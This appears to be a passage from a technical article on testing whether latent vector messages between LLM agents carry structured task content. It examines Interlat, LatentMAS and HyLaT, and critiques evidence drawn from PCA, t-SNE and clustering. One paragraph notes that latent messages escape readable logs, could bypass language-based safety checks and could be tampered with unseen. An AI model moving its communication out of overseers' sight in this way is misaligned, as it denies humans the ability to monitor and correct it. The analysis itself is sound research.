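# Testing whether continuous messages between AI agents carry structured, task-dependent content

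## Latent messages between agents, and four claims made about them

A multi-agent system built on large language models divides a task among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions: one may draft a plan, another may look for mistakes in it, and a third may carry it out. In most such systems the agents send each other text. Latent communication replaces the text with arrays of numbers that a model computes internally before it produces words. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviewed eighteen latent communication methods that had appeared by July 2026. Their developers commonly report better answers, faster ones, or both, and some also hold that the messages carry structured content about the task. Because nobody can check this claim by reading the messages, investigators must test it indirectly. They measure how messages differ from one another, or swap or damage them and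 record the effect on the receiving agent's answers.

### What a language model has to send

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. The vector for one token position at one layer is called a *hidden state*. The model multiplies the last layer's hidden state by an output matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token from them.

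In each layer, an operation called attention lets a position use information from earlier positions. The layer computes two vectors for every position, a key and a value. It also computes a third vector, the query, for the current position. The better the query matches an earlier key, the more the corresponding value contributes to the current hidden state. The keys and values of past positions don't change as the text grows, so the model stores them in a *key-value cache* instead of recomputing them. The cache covers every layer and every position the model has processed, which makes it much larger than the hidden states of a single layer.

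According to Liu, one sampled token carries at most 15 to 17 bits of information, while one hidden state has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. This comparison somewhat overstates the latent channel's advantage, because a text message has many tokens and a vector's capacity is only an upper limit on what it might hold about the task.

The *sender* is the agent that produces a message, and the *receiver* is the agent that takes it as input. A *latent message* is any continuous array (embeddings, hidden states or a key-value cache) that passes from sender to receiver without first becoming text. Software extracts the array from the sender, converts it if necessary into a form that suits the receiver, transports it, and injects it into the receiver's computation. A trained module that does the conversion is called an *adapter*. A message is *matched* if the sender produced it for the example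 the receiver is solving, and *mismatched* if the same sender produced it for a different example.

### Hidden states through a trained adapter

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Interlat, a system with one sender and one receiver. Its main test bed is ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household chores. The receiver issues commands such as "open" or "heat" and has twenty steps to finish a chore, for example finding two newspapers and putting them in an armchair.

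The sender writes a step-by-step plan for the chore. For each of the plan's $L$ tokens, the software keeps the last-layer hidden state from which the model predicted that token. These $L$ hidden states, stacked into a matrix $H$, are the message, and the plan's text is not sent. An adapter, made of a small self-attention layer and a projection, rescales the states. The receiver's input consists of the embeddings of its ordinary prompt, a start marker, the adapted states, and an end marker. The receiver's first layer processes the adapted states as it would the embeddings of $L$ more tokens.

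The prompt before the message already describes the room and states the chore, so the receiver can attempt the whole task without the message. This complicates almost every test of what the message contributes.

Training adjusts the receiver so as to minimise a sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_S\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} + \lambda_A\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$$

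The task loss is the usual cross-entropy, which falls as the model gives more probability to the correct response. On its own it leaves a shortcut open, since the receiver can learn to respond from its prompt and disregard $H$. The separation loss is meant to close the shortcut. The software runs the receiver once with the matched message $H$ and once with a mismatched message $\tilde{H}$ from the same training batch, and compares the two probability distributions over the next token:

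$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} \mathrm{JS}\big(p(\cdot \mid C_t, H),\; p(\cdot \mid C_t, \tilde{H})\big)$$

$S$ is the set of token positions in the correct response, and $C_t$ is the text before position $t$. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, when no token has positive probability under both. Because of the minus sign, minimizing the loss pushes the two distributions apart.

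A receiver could satisfy this term by shifting probability to odd tokens that differ between the two runs. The alignment loss discourages this by keeping the output under $H$ close to the output the receiver produces when it gets the sender's plan as plain text. It uses a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions and a cosine distance between the scores behind them. Du and colleagues also train the receiver with a curriculum that replaces the first part of the message with the embeddings of the plan's actual words. The share replaced is chosen at random, from none to all of the message in steps of a tenth.

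The printed formula for the separation loss does not match the training curve in the same paper. Under the formula, the loss is 0 when the receiver treats both messages alike and becomes negative as its outputs diverge. The reported curve stays near 0.69 for about 2,000 steps and then drops sharply. Du and colleagues interpret the drop as the moment the receiver begins to use the message. A loss of ln 2 (about 0.69) minus the divergence would produce such a curve and train the receiver in the same way, so the printed formula may just be missing that constant.

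More importantly, the task and alignment losses keep the receiver's output sensible when the message is matched, but no term does this when the message is mismatched. Training can therefore widen the gap between the two outputs by improving the matched answers or by making the mismatched ones worse. A later finding that Interlat's receiver does worse with the wrong message would partly reflect what the loss trained it to do.

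A 7-billion-parameter receiver trained with the full recipe completes 70.48% of chores in the benchmark's "seen" split. The rate falls to 4.05% without the adapter, 33.10% without the curriculum, 56.90% without the alignment loss and 58.81% without the separation loss. Du and colleagues attribute the last figure to the receiver learning to ignore the message. The score is consistent with this, because a version with no communication reaches 62.14%, but a receiver that used the message badly could score the same.

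In a second stage, Du and colleagues shorten the message. They freeze the receiver and the adapter and train a new sender that feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input. This sender produces a fixed number of vectors, as few as eight, without writing any words. They train it with three losses. The first is the receiver's cross-entropy on the correct response. The second penalises differences between the receiver's output under the short and the full message, with most weight on positions where the full message makes the receiver's prediction more certain than no message does. The third keeps the average direction of the short message, after the adapter, close to that of the full one. With eight vectors, the success rate is 66.43%, and producing the message takes 0.20 seconds instead of 9.19.

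### A cache handed over without training

LatentMAS, described in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), needs no training. In its sequential form, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work one after another, all with layers of the same shape. The planner processes its instructions and the question, then multiplies its last hidden state $h$ by a fixed matrix $W_a$ and uses the result as its next input in place of a word. It repeats this for a set number of latent steps. In the experiments, accuracy peaked at around 40 to 80 steps.

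The matrix $W_a$ is necessary because last-layer hidden states have different statistics from the embeddings that the first layer normally receives. Zou and colleagues compute it once from the model's weights. The model has an input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, with one embedding per token, and an output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, with one scoring vector per token. They use ridge regression to find the linear map $W_a$ that carries the scoring vectors as closely as possible onto the embeddings.

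After the latent steps, the software copies the planner's keys and values from every layer and places them in front of the critic's keys and values at the same layer. The critic then attends to the planner's positions as if they were at the start of its own text. The critic and refiner pass on their caches in the same way, and only the solver writes an answer.

The cache holds the sender's prompt as well as its latent steps, so the message includes the question itself. The solver also receives the question as text, with an instruction to ignore the latent information if it does not help. Both details matter for any test of this system. Zou and colleagues call the transfer lossless and prove that a receiver computes the same output from the cache as it would from the sender's original inputs and outputs. The proof does not establish how much of the transmitted content affects the answer. Neither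 do their average accuracy gains for the sequential form, which are 14.6% over a single model and 2.8% over agents that exchange text. Other designs mix the two approaches. Cache-to-Cache, for example, transfers a cache but merges it into the receiver's through a trained module.

Text messages also serve as a log that engineers can read to find which agent made a mistake and reviewers can check for signs of harmful intent. Du and colleagues acknowledge that latent messages make debugging and monitoring harder and could in theory bypass safety mechanisms that work on language. Liu also warns of tampering, since altered or stale arrays can affect later answers without leaving a readable trace.

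Zou and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a debug mode in which each agent also writes text from the same context. They compared this text with the final answer on 100 arithmetic problems. The text was correct for 77 of the 80 problems with a correct final answer and wrong for 18 of the 20 with a wrong one. The debug mode is useful for finding errors, but the agent produces the text alongside the message and does not translate the message into text. Easy problems would tend to give correct text and correct answers even if the message contained nothing.

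### Four claims

Descriptions of latent messages often slide from one claim to another. Du and colleagues, for example, take a two-dimensional plot in which messages group by type of chore as a sign that the messages enable the receiver to tell the types apart. The plot concerns the messages, while the conclusion concerns the receiver. At least four claims need separate evidence:

1. *Variation*: the message changes when the input changes.
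2. *Organisation*: the changes follow task variables, such as the type of chore or the object to fetch.
3. *Dependence*: the receiver's output changes when the message changes or disappears.
4. *Specific benefit*: the matched message helps the receiver in a way that a mismatched one does not.

Variation can hold without organisation. Suppose a sender uses its prompt as the seed of a random-number generator and transmits the first thousand numbers. Each prompt gets its own message, but the messages for "heat an egg" and "heat a potato" have no more in common than either has with the message for "find two newspapers". Someone with a complete list of prompts could still look up which prompt produced a given message, so strictly speaking the message contains all the information needed to identify its prompt. But a rule worked out on one set of prompts would fail on the next, so organisation has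 to mean a pattern that carries over to new examples.

A message can be organised without the receiver depending on it. For example, a message could be a single number, 1 for chores that involve heating and 0 for the rest, which the adapter then multiplies by zero. The message encodes the type of chore before it reaches the adapter, but the receiver gets the same input every time. Even with a working adapter, the receiver may not have learned to get the type of chore from the message if its prompt already states the chore.

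Now imagine a receiver that gives short, careless answers to a bare question but works through more steps whenever some latent message stands in front of it. Removing the message lowers its score. Substituting a message from another problem leaves the score where it was. The output depends on the message, and the matched message brings no specific benefit. Three differences in performance keep such cases apart. The *system effect* is performance with the matched message minus performance with none. The *generic effect* is performance with a mismatched message minus performance with none, and the *pairing effect* is performance with the matched message minus performance with a mismatched one. By simple arithmetic,

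$$\text{system effect} = \text{generic effect} + \text{pairing effect}.$$

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2027) measured all three in LatentMAS. With Qwen3-8B on 40 competition mathematics problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, the system effect was 10.00 percentage points, a net gain of four problems. Mismatched messages, averaged over four substitutes for each problem, retained 8.13 of those points. The pairing effect was 1.88 points, less than one problem, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. Forty problems are too few to rule out a benefit specific to the matched message, but the results show that it would be misleading to credit the ten points to the content of the messages.

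Establishing a specific benefit also establishes variation and dependence, because identical or unused messages could not produce a pairing effect. It does not establish that the messages are organised by any variable an investigator has named. A positive pairing effect can also occur when the mismatched message misleads the receiver and the matched one does nothing, so researchers need a comparison with no message to tell whether the matched message helped.

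### Signalling without listening

Researchers on emergent communication, who train agents from scratch and let them develop their own signals, encountered the gap between organisation and dependence some years earlier. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *positive signalling* from *positive listening*. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or how it acts. It shows positive listening if some message from another agent changes its behaviour, compared with a message of all zeros. Positive listening corresponds to dependence. Positive signalling is looser than organisation, because even the random-number sender meets the bare definition, but it comes closer to organisation when an investigator measures it against a named variable.

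Lowe and colleagues used a simple game to show that agents can learn to signal even when others do not listen. In each round, two agents see a table of new random payoffs, send each other one symbol from a small alphabet, and then choose their actions simultaneously. After training, Lowe and colleagues calculated the mutual information between the symbol an agent sends and the action it then takes, a measure known as speaker consistency. It was 0.202 for 2×2 payoff tables, 0.510 for 4×4 and 0.541 for 8×8, compared with at most 0.016 for random symbols, so the agents seemed to be announcing their moves.

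The announcements had almost no effect. When Lowe and colleagues changed the symbol an agent received, the measured influence on its choice of action was within 2% of its minimum in 89.3% of the 2×2 games and in 99.9% of the 8×8 games. They also trained new agents with a scrambled channel that replaced each symbol sent with a random one. Speaker consistency was still 0.198, 0.487 and 0.597, even though the symbols sent could no longer influence anything.

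This happened because each agent used the same hidden layers to choose its action and its symbol. To choose actions well, those layers have to separate situations by the action they call for, and the symbols then reflect this separation even if the part of the network that outputs them is not trained. With separate networks for actions and symbols, speaker consistency fell to 0.028, 0.124 and 0.020. The receiving agents also had little to gain from the symbols, since a classifier predicted the other agent's action about as well from the payoffs alone as from the payoffs and the symbol together.

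Both conditions recur in language-model systems. Interlat's first-stage sender transmits the hidden states it uses to predict its own next words, so they would reflect the task even if there were no receiver. The receivers in Interlat and LatentMAS also have the task in their prompts, much as the game-playing agents could see the payoffs. We should therefore expect the messages to be organised by default. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) makes the general point that a receiver may be ignoring messages however informative they are.

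Positive listening is not a demanding standard either. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks can fail on inputs unlike their training inputs, so setting the messages to zero may hurt performance even if they contain nothing useful. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak requirement and adds a stricter variant. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) uses the term more broadly, counting a message as listened to even if the agent processes it and then disregards it, which would not count as dependence here. Zhang and Emu apply both terms to latent messages in a sense closer to the original. They use signalling to mean that a specified fact about the sender, mainly whether its own answer is correct, can be decoded from the message, and listening to mean that the receiver's predicted tokens shift when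 the message is absent.

### Which test bears on which claim

Describing the tests requires four more terms. A *projection* reduces messages from many dimensions to two so that they can be plotted. A *probe* is a small classifier or regressor trained to predict a chosen variable from the message. A *permutation null* is the range of results obtained after shuffling the labels, which shows what to expect from chance alone. A *surrogate message* is an artificial message that keeps chosen statistics of real messages, such as their mean and covariance, but is otherwise random.

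| Test | What it compares | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional plot | Projected messages, coloured by task type | Variation; a hint of organisation |
| Clustering in the full space | Distances within and between task types, against a permutation null | Organisation |
| Probe | Predictions of a variable on new messages, against a permutation null | Organisation |
| Removal | Matched message and no message | Dependence on the presence of a message |
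| Replacement | Matched and mismatched messages | Dependence on which message arrives; specific benefit, if the measure is task performance |
| Noise, surrogates, rotation | Matched messages and damaged or artificial ones | Dependence on finer detail in the message |
| Targeted edit | A message before and after a change to one encoded fact | Dependence on a named piece of content |

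## Plotting messages in two dimensions, and why the plot is weak evidence

The papers on Interlat and a later system, HyLaT, both present scatter plots as evidence that the systems' messages are organised by task. Each point stands for one message, and its colour shows the type of task. If points of the same colour lie together, the messages seem to encode the type of task.

To make the plot, an investigator first turns each message into a single vector. Interlat's messages vary in length, so the usual solution is mean pooling, which averages a message's $L$ hidden states:

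$$\bar h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} h_\ell$$

The investigator projects these vectors, then colours the points by a label that the projection did not use. Mean pooling loses the order of the states, which matters in a plan. The receiver gets every state in sequence, not the pooled vector shown in the plot.

### Two published plots

Du and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA), a linear projection, to 3,119 mean-pooled messages from ALFWorld's training set. They coloured the messages by the benchmark's six task templates: placing an object, cleaning and placing it, heating and placing it, cooling and placing it, looking in a receptacle, and looking at an object. The groups range from 187 to 848 messages, and another 14 messages are labelled "other".

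They report a dense central cluster for the plain pick-and-place chores. Heating and cooling chores occupy adjacent but separable regions, and the two kinds of looking chore have their own concentrations. They argue that the separation must come from task semantics in the dominant dimensions of the messages, not from projection artefacts, because PCA preserves global variance and does not emphasise local neighbourhoods. They call the analysis preliminary in their limitations section.

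*HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents debate a question over several rounds. In each round, every agent produces six latent vectors and then a short text answer, and the other agents receive both at the start of the next round. Mou and colleagues collected 180 latent vectors from the final round for each of five question-answering datasets. After PCA, vectors from the same dataset formed compact, well-separated clusters, and two components accounted for 70.5% of the variance. They conclude that the latent channel organises information by semantic content rather than surface form, along a few dominant semantic directions.

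The plotted vectors come from the final round of the debate, so no other agent receives them, and the agent uses them only to produce its own text answer. Vectors from earlier rounds may well look similar, since the same model produces them in the same way.

Mou and colleagues instead examined the model's attention for signs that agents use each other's messages. For a sample question, they listed the tokens that received the most attention at four moments in the debate. When an agent began its latent vectors in the second round, the other agents' latent vectors from the first round dominated the list. When it wrote its second answer, it attended to the other agents' text and to its own latent vectors. Mou and colleagues call this suggestive and add that attention patterns are not causal explanations.

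The lists show why the caution is necessary. The marker that opens every text ranks first at all four moments. In a model that attends only to earlier positions, this marker has the same keys and values whatever the question, so it gives the agent no information about the task. A latent vector may likewise receive heavy attention without carrying any such information.

### What PCA keeps

Suppose there are $n$ pooled messages $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in $d$ dimensions, with mean $\bar x$. Their covariance matrix is

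$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)(x_i-\bar x)^\top$$

and their variance along a unit vector $w$ is $w^\top S w$. The first principal component is the unit vector that makes this variance as large as possible. The second does the same among all vectors at right angles to the first. Maximising under the constraint $w^\top w = 1$ leads to the equation

$$Sw = \lambda w,$$

so the components are eigenvectors of $S$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance along each. The plot shows $w_1^\top(x_i-\bar x)$ against $w_2^\top(x_i-\bar x)$. The share of variance it retains is $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d)$.

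Interlat's argument about artefacts is partly right. If $W$ is the matrix with $w_1$ and $w_2$ as its columns, then for any two messages $x$ and $y$

$$\|W^\top(x-y)\| \le \|x-y\|.$$

PCA can therefore shrink the distance between two messages but not increase it. If a straight line separates two colours in the plot, a flat boundary separates the same messages in the full space, so the gap is not an artifact of PCA.

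This guarantee does not extend to groups that overlap or touch in the plot, because they may be far apart in a direction that the plot omits. The plot also doesn't show what caused a gap. The claim that the semantics lie in the dominant dimensions depends on how much of the variance the two components explain, which Du and colleagues do not report in their text.

### A difference that the plot hides

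Imagine 100-dimensional messages about two equally common types of chore. Two directions have variance 100 each and reflect irrelevant properties, such as room size and the sender's style. Another 97 directions have variance 1. In the last direction, messages are normally distributed with variance 1 around a mean of +3 for one type of chore and −3 for the other.

The variance along this last direction is $1 + 3^2 = 10$, so the total variance is $200 + 97 + 10 = 307$. The first two components are the irrelevant directions, which account for $200/307$, or 65%, of the variance. The types have the same distribution in both, so the plot shows one blob of mixed colours.

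Yet a simple rule based on the sign of the last coordinate nearly always identifies the type. It errs only when that coordinate is more than three standard deviations from its mean in the wrong direction, which happens for 0.13% of messages, or about one in 740.

In this example, a plot of the third component would reveal the two types. If ten of the 97 minor directions had variance 20 instead of 1, the informative direction would be the thirteenth component, which few investigators would plot.

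Such hidden differences occur in real data. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) ran PCA on 3,450 human genotypes from 26 populations. One group overlapped with others in the two-dimensional plot but stood apart on the third component. *Accuracy, robustness and scalability of dimensionality reduction methods for single-cell RNA-seq analysis* reports that clustering mouse stem cells worked well on 20 principal components, but two-dimensional plots made from the same components often failed to show clear clusters.

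### Colours that separate for the wrong reason

The opposite failure is a plot whose colours separate because of message length, answer format or vocabulary. Length can do this through mean pooling alone. Suppose every plan opens with the same stock phrase of $m$ tokens, whose hidden states average $a$. Suppose also that the remaining states average $b$ whatever the chore, so that the pooled message contains no information about the chore except its length. Then

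$$\bar h = b + \frac{m}{L}(a-b).$$

If the phrase has ten tokens, a 40-token plan lies a quarter of the way from $b$ to $a$, and a 100-token plan lies a tenth of the way. Heating an object before placing it takes more steps than just placing it. If the heating plans are also longer, the two colours will separate.

Vocabulary is probably a stronger influence on Interlat's plot. The sender predicts its next words from the hidden states it transmits, so the average of those states should resemble a tally of the words in the plan. Plans for heating chores tend to mention a microwave, and plans for cooling chores a fridge. The colours could therefore separate even if the sender had put the steps in a useless order. The messages would still be organised by type of chore, but that wouldn't be evidence that they convey a plan.

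The same problem undermines HyLaT's contrast between semantic content and surface form, because the evaluation datasets differ in both. For example, StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions and CommonsenseQA asks multiple-choice ones, and the prompt template has a slot for answer-format instructions. To separate the effects of content and form, Mou and colleagues would have to vary one while holding the other constant, for instance by rewriting all the questions in the same format.

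Vectors can cluster by subject matter even when no second agent is involved and nobody has trained them as messages. de Bodt and colleagues plotted 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by a 768-dimensional vector from a language model. Two non-linear projections, t-SNE and UMAP, showed clusters for topics such as video games and mathematics.

The choice of datasets also affects HyLaT's figure of 70.5%. The centres of five groups span at most four dimensions. If the five datasets are very different, the distances between groups will account for most of the variance, and a few components will hold most of it, whatever makes the groups different. A sample from a single dataset could give a much lower figure.

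### Six groups on a flat page

Interlat's plot also invites comparisons between groups, such as the remark that heating and cooling chores are adjacent to the central cluster. A flat page often cannot show such relations faithfully. Suppose the centres $c_1, \dots, c_6$ of the six groups are all at distance $r$ from one another. Measure the first five from the sixth, so that $v_i = c_i - c_6$. Each $v_i$ has length $r$, and because $\|v_i - v_j\|^2 = r^2$ as well, $v_i^\top v_j = r^2/2$ for every pair. The matrix of these products is

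$$G = \frac{r^2}{2}(I + J),$$

where $I$ is the $5\times5$ identity matrix and $J$ is a $5\times5$ matrix of ones. Its eigenvalues are $r^2/2$, four times over, and $3r^2$. None of them is zero, so the five vectors are linearly independent and the six centres need five dimensions. A plane has room for only three equidistant points.

If the groups are equally large, the variance between their centres is spread evenly over the five dimensions, and a two-dimensional plot can show at most 40% of it. Sampling noise then determines which two directions PCA selects. The plot may place the centres at the corners of a regular hexagon, where opposite corners are twice as far apart as neighbouring ones, or it may place one group in the middle and the other five around it. A central cluster like that of the pick-and-place chores can therefore appear even if these chores are no closer to the other types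 than the other types are to each other.

### Curves from smooth noise

PCA can also produce suggestive shapes from data without meaningful structure, as Shinn (2023) demonstrated in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*. Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in their commentary, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, that when signals are smooth in time or space, or are shifted copies of one another, the principal components oscillate even if the signals do not.

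The reason is easiest to see for measurements around a ring, where the covariance between positions $s$ and $t$ depends only on their separation, $S_{st} = c(s-t)$. For any wave that fits the ring a whole number of times,

$$\sum_t c(s-t)\,e^{i\omega t} = \hat c(\omega)\,e^{i\omega s},$$

where $\hat c(\omega)$ is a number that does not depend on $s$. The waves are thus eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which makes them principal components. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives a corresponding result for physical systems on a regular grid.

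Plotting the successive vectors of one latent message as a path can mislead investigators. In HyLaT and LatentMAS, the sender feeds each hidden state back to produce the next, so neighbouring vectors may be similar. A random walk is a simple model of such a sequence. For a long random walk in many dimensions, the coordinate on the first principal component follows half a cosine wave over time, and the coordinate on the second follows a whole one. Plotted against each other, they form a smooth U. The two components account for $6/\pi^2$ and $6/(4\pi^2)$ of the variance, 76% in total. Because random steps can produce this shape, the arms and bend of a U are weak evidence that a message contains the stages of a plan.

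HyLaT's plotted vectors come from separate questions, so this mechanism may not explain their clusters. But the random walk shows that a high share of variance is not evidence of semantic directions. The share is also a poor guide to whether a plot will reveal anything, as the following cases show.

| Data | Variance in two components | What the PCA plot shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 76% | A smooth U without meaning |
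| HyLaT's vectors (Mou and colleagues) | 70.5% | Clusters by dataset |
| The 100-dimensional example | 65% | One blob, despite two distinct types |
| Mouse brain cells (de Bodt and colleagues) | 49.1% | Three major classes of cell |
| Wikipedia paragraphs (de Bodt and colleagues) | 6.6% | A fuzzy cloud, despite many topics |
| Human genotypes (de Bodt and colleagues) | 5.8% | Axes that follow geographic ancestry |

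### How t-SNE and UMAP distort

t-SNE and UMAP keep near neighbours together at the expense of long distances. They often show clusters that PCA hides, but they lack PCA's guarantee that a gap in the plot is at least as wide in the full space.

t-SNE first converts the distances from each point $i$ into probabilities:

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

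The software chooses the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each point to match a setting called perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours given significant weight. It averages $P_{j|i}$ and $P_{i|j}$ to get one similarity per pair. Similarities in the plot are proportional to $1/(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)$, where $y_i$ is the plotted position of point $i$. The software moves the plotted points to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of similarities.

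The separate widths $\sigma_i$ remove differences in density. Suppose two clusters are far apart and have the same number of points, but one is ten times as spread out as the other. The distances within the looser cluster are ten times as large, but so are its widths, so the ratios in the formula stay the same. Nothing in the formula therefore makes t-SNE draw the looser cluster larger than the tighter one.

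t-SNE also discards absolute separation. Adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. Suppose points are at distance 1 from members of their own cluster and at distance 2 from members of the other. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.20, so the clusters are barely distinct, but the t-SNE plot is the same.

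Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this cancellation to show that a perfectly clustered plot can come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters. They also prove that any plot t-SNE can settle on can come from data whose points are all almost equally far apart. In one demonstration, they changed the distances among 200 equidistant points by about 1% and got very different plots.

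Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that t-SNE recovers well-separated clusters. Both results can hold, because a method that always shows strong clusters may show weak ones just as clearly. This has an advantage too. Independent noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, so t-SNE can bring out a pattern that the noise would otherwise hide, although the plot will not show how faint the pattern was.

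A single point can affect a t-SNE plot too much or too little. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at their common mean. That point became the nearest neighbour of most others, and the two clusters vanished from the plot. t-SNE can also hide extreme outliers. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, it mixed the 50 fraudulent ones in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. t-SNE is therefore an unreliable way to find a corrupted message. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, but, like t-SNE, it made strong and weak clusters look similar.

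### The dispute over single-cell plots

Biologists have argued about these plots the most, because they use them to sort cells by gene activity. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot with those in the original data and found an average dissimilarity above 70%. The ratio of the largest to the smallest distance within a group of cells increased 4- to 200-fold. To show how little the overall shape means, they trained a network to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant. The elephant preserved distances within and between cell types about as well as t-SNE or UMAP, by their measures.

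Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced those scores but objected that the scores measure only distance. They found that a cell's neighbours in the plot belonged to its own type more than 90% of the time for t-SNE and UMAP, but less than 62% of the time for two-dimensional PCA and for the elephant. Fewer than 40% of the original nearest neighbours remained neighbours in any of the plots. t-SNE and UMAP thus tend to replace a cell's neighbours with other cells of the same type.

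The disagreement is mainly about whether such plots are useful for exploration. Lause and colleagues agree that the plots distort distances and that any finding must be checked in the full space. For latent messages, their results support using t-SNE or UMAP to look for possible groups. PCA's low scores are another reason not to treat a blob as evidence that messages lack organisation.

Results also change with the settings. *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* cites Wattenberg and colleagues (2016) as finding that t-SNE may show very different numbers of clusters at different perplexities. When Chari and Pachter changed the number of neighbours from 5 to 50, cell populations that had seemed unique to one experimental condition merged with the others. Results also depend on chance, because UMAP starts from partly random choices. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows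 UMAP plots of the same data with identical default settings, and some of the plots contain artefacts that others lack.

A simple precaution is to vary the plot's settings and distrust any pattern that does not persist. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) did this for a UMAP plot of a language model's internal structure, varying the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissing any pattern that did not appear in every version. This rules out patterns that depend on the settings, but colours could still separate because of message length.

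### What to report beside a plot

A plot helps people notice things they hadn't thought to look for. de Bodt and colleagues describe how researchers have used plots to find duplicated samples, wrong labels and differences between batches of measurements. A plot of latent messages could reveal that a sender gives nearly the same message for every chore, or that half the messages came from an older version of the model. It can also suggest a hypothesis, such as that messages about heating differ from messages about cooling. The investigator can then test the hypothesis on new messages in the full space.

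Readers can judge a plot only if they know what the points are. The investigator should state which layer the vectors come from, how they were pooled, whether they precede or follow the adapter, and how many separate tasks each colour represents. In a debate like HyLaT's, several agents answer the same question, so 180 vectors may come from far fewer than 180 questions. A PCA plot should come with the variance of each component and plots of the next few components. For t-SNE or UMAP, readers need the settings and several runs with different random seeds.

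The same points should also be coloured by message length, answer format and source dataset. If one of these colourings shows groups as separate as those in the colouring by task, the clusters could reflect that property instead of the task. For Interlat, it would also help to plot the averaged word embeddings of each written plan. If the chores separate equally well there, the vocabulary of the plans is enough to explain the clusters.

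## Measuring clusters in the full space, before and after the adapter

To test whether messages group by task, the investigator measures whether messages about the same type of chore lie closer together than messages about different types. The distances are measured between the full message vectors, which avoids the distortions of a two-dimensional plot, and the result is compared with a permutation null. Repeating the measurement on the adapter's output shows whether the adapter changed the grouping.

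### Labels before clusters

The investigator needs to fix the labels before looking for clusters. A clustering algorithm divides any data into groups of nearby points, so a later test of whether those groups differ will almost always find that they do. Suppose 100 messages vary in a single coordinate, which follows a normal distribution. An algorithm set to find two clusters will split the messages near the middle. The two halves then have means about 0.8 standard deviations on either side of the centre, and the difference between them accounts for $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of the variance. Hardly any random relabelling of the messages would match that figure, so a permutation test would give a strong result even though the data has no groups.

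Trying many labels on the same messages causes a milder version of the problem. With ten unrelated sets of labels and a 5% threshold for each, the chance that at least one passes by luck is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The ALFWorld templates avoid this because they come with the benchmark. Researchers can still run a clustering algorithm without giving it the labels, then compare its clusters with the labels using the adjusted Rand index, which averages 0 for random groupings and is 1 for identical ones.

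### Pooling, distance and dominant dimensions

Mean pooling loses the order of a message's states. If all messages have the same length, the investigator can join the states end to end instead. *LatentLens* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of LatentMAS, did this with the twenty latent states that each agent produced. The investigator should choose between pooling and joining in advance, for the same reason as with the labels.

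The usual distances are Euclidean distance and one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. In many language models, a few dimensions of the hidden state take far larger values than the rest, and these dominate both measures. Suppose every message has the value 100 in one dimension, and the remaining dimensions form a vector of length 10. Even if two messages point in opposite directions in all the remaining dimensions, their cosine is

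$$\frac{100^2 - 10^2}{100^2 + 10^2} = 0.98.$$

Subtracting the mean of all messages removes the shared part, and the cosine for these two drops to −1 if the remainders average zero.

Centring does not help when the large dimension varies from message to message. For example, six messages might have two coordinates each, with the heating chores at (0, 0), (100, 0) and (200, 0) and the cooling chores at (0, 3), (100, 3) and (200, 3). The second coordinate identifies the type perfectly, but every message's nearest neighbour belongs to the other type. After each coordinate is divided by its standard deviation (about 81.6 for the first and 1.5 for the second), every message's nearest neighbour belongs to its own type.

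Standardising gives every dimension equal weight, even one that contains little but rounding noise. Whitening, which also removes the correlations between dimensions, needs an invertible covariance matrix and therefore more messages than dimensions. Interlat's 7-billion-parameter sender has hidden states with 3,584 dimensions, so the 3,119 messages that Du and colleagues plotted would be too few without some regularisation. It is best to report both raw and standardised results, because nobody knows beforehand which dimensions the receiver uses.

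### Three statistics and their null

The *silhouette* of message $i$ compares $a_i$, its average distance to other messages with the same label, with $b_i$, its average distance to messages in the closest other group:

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

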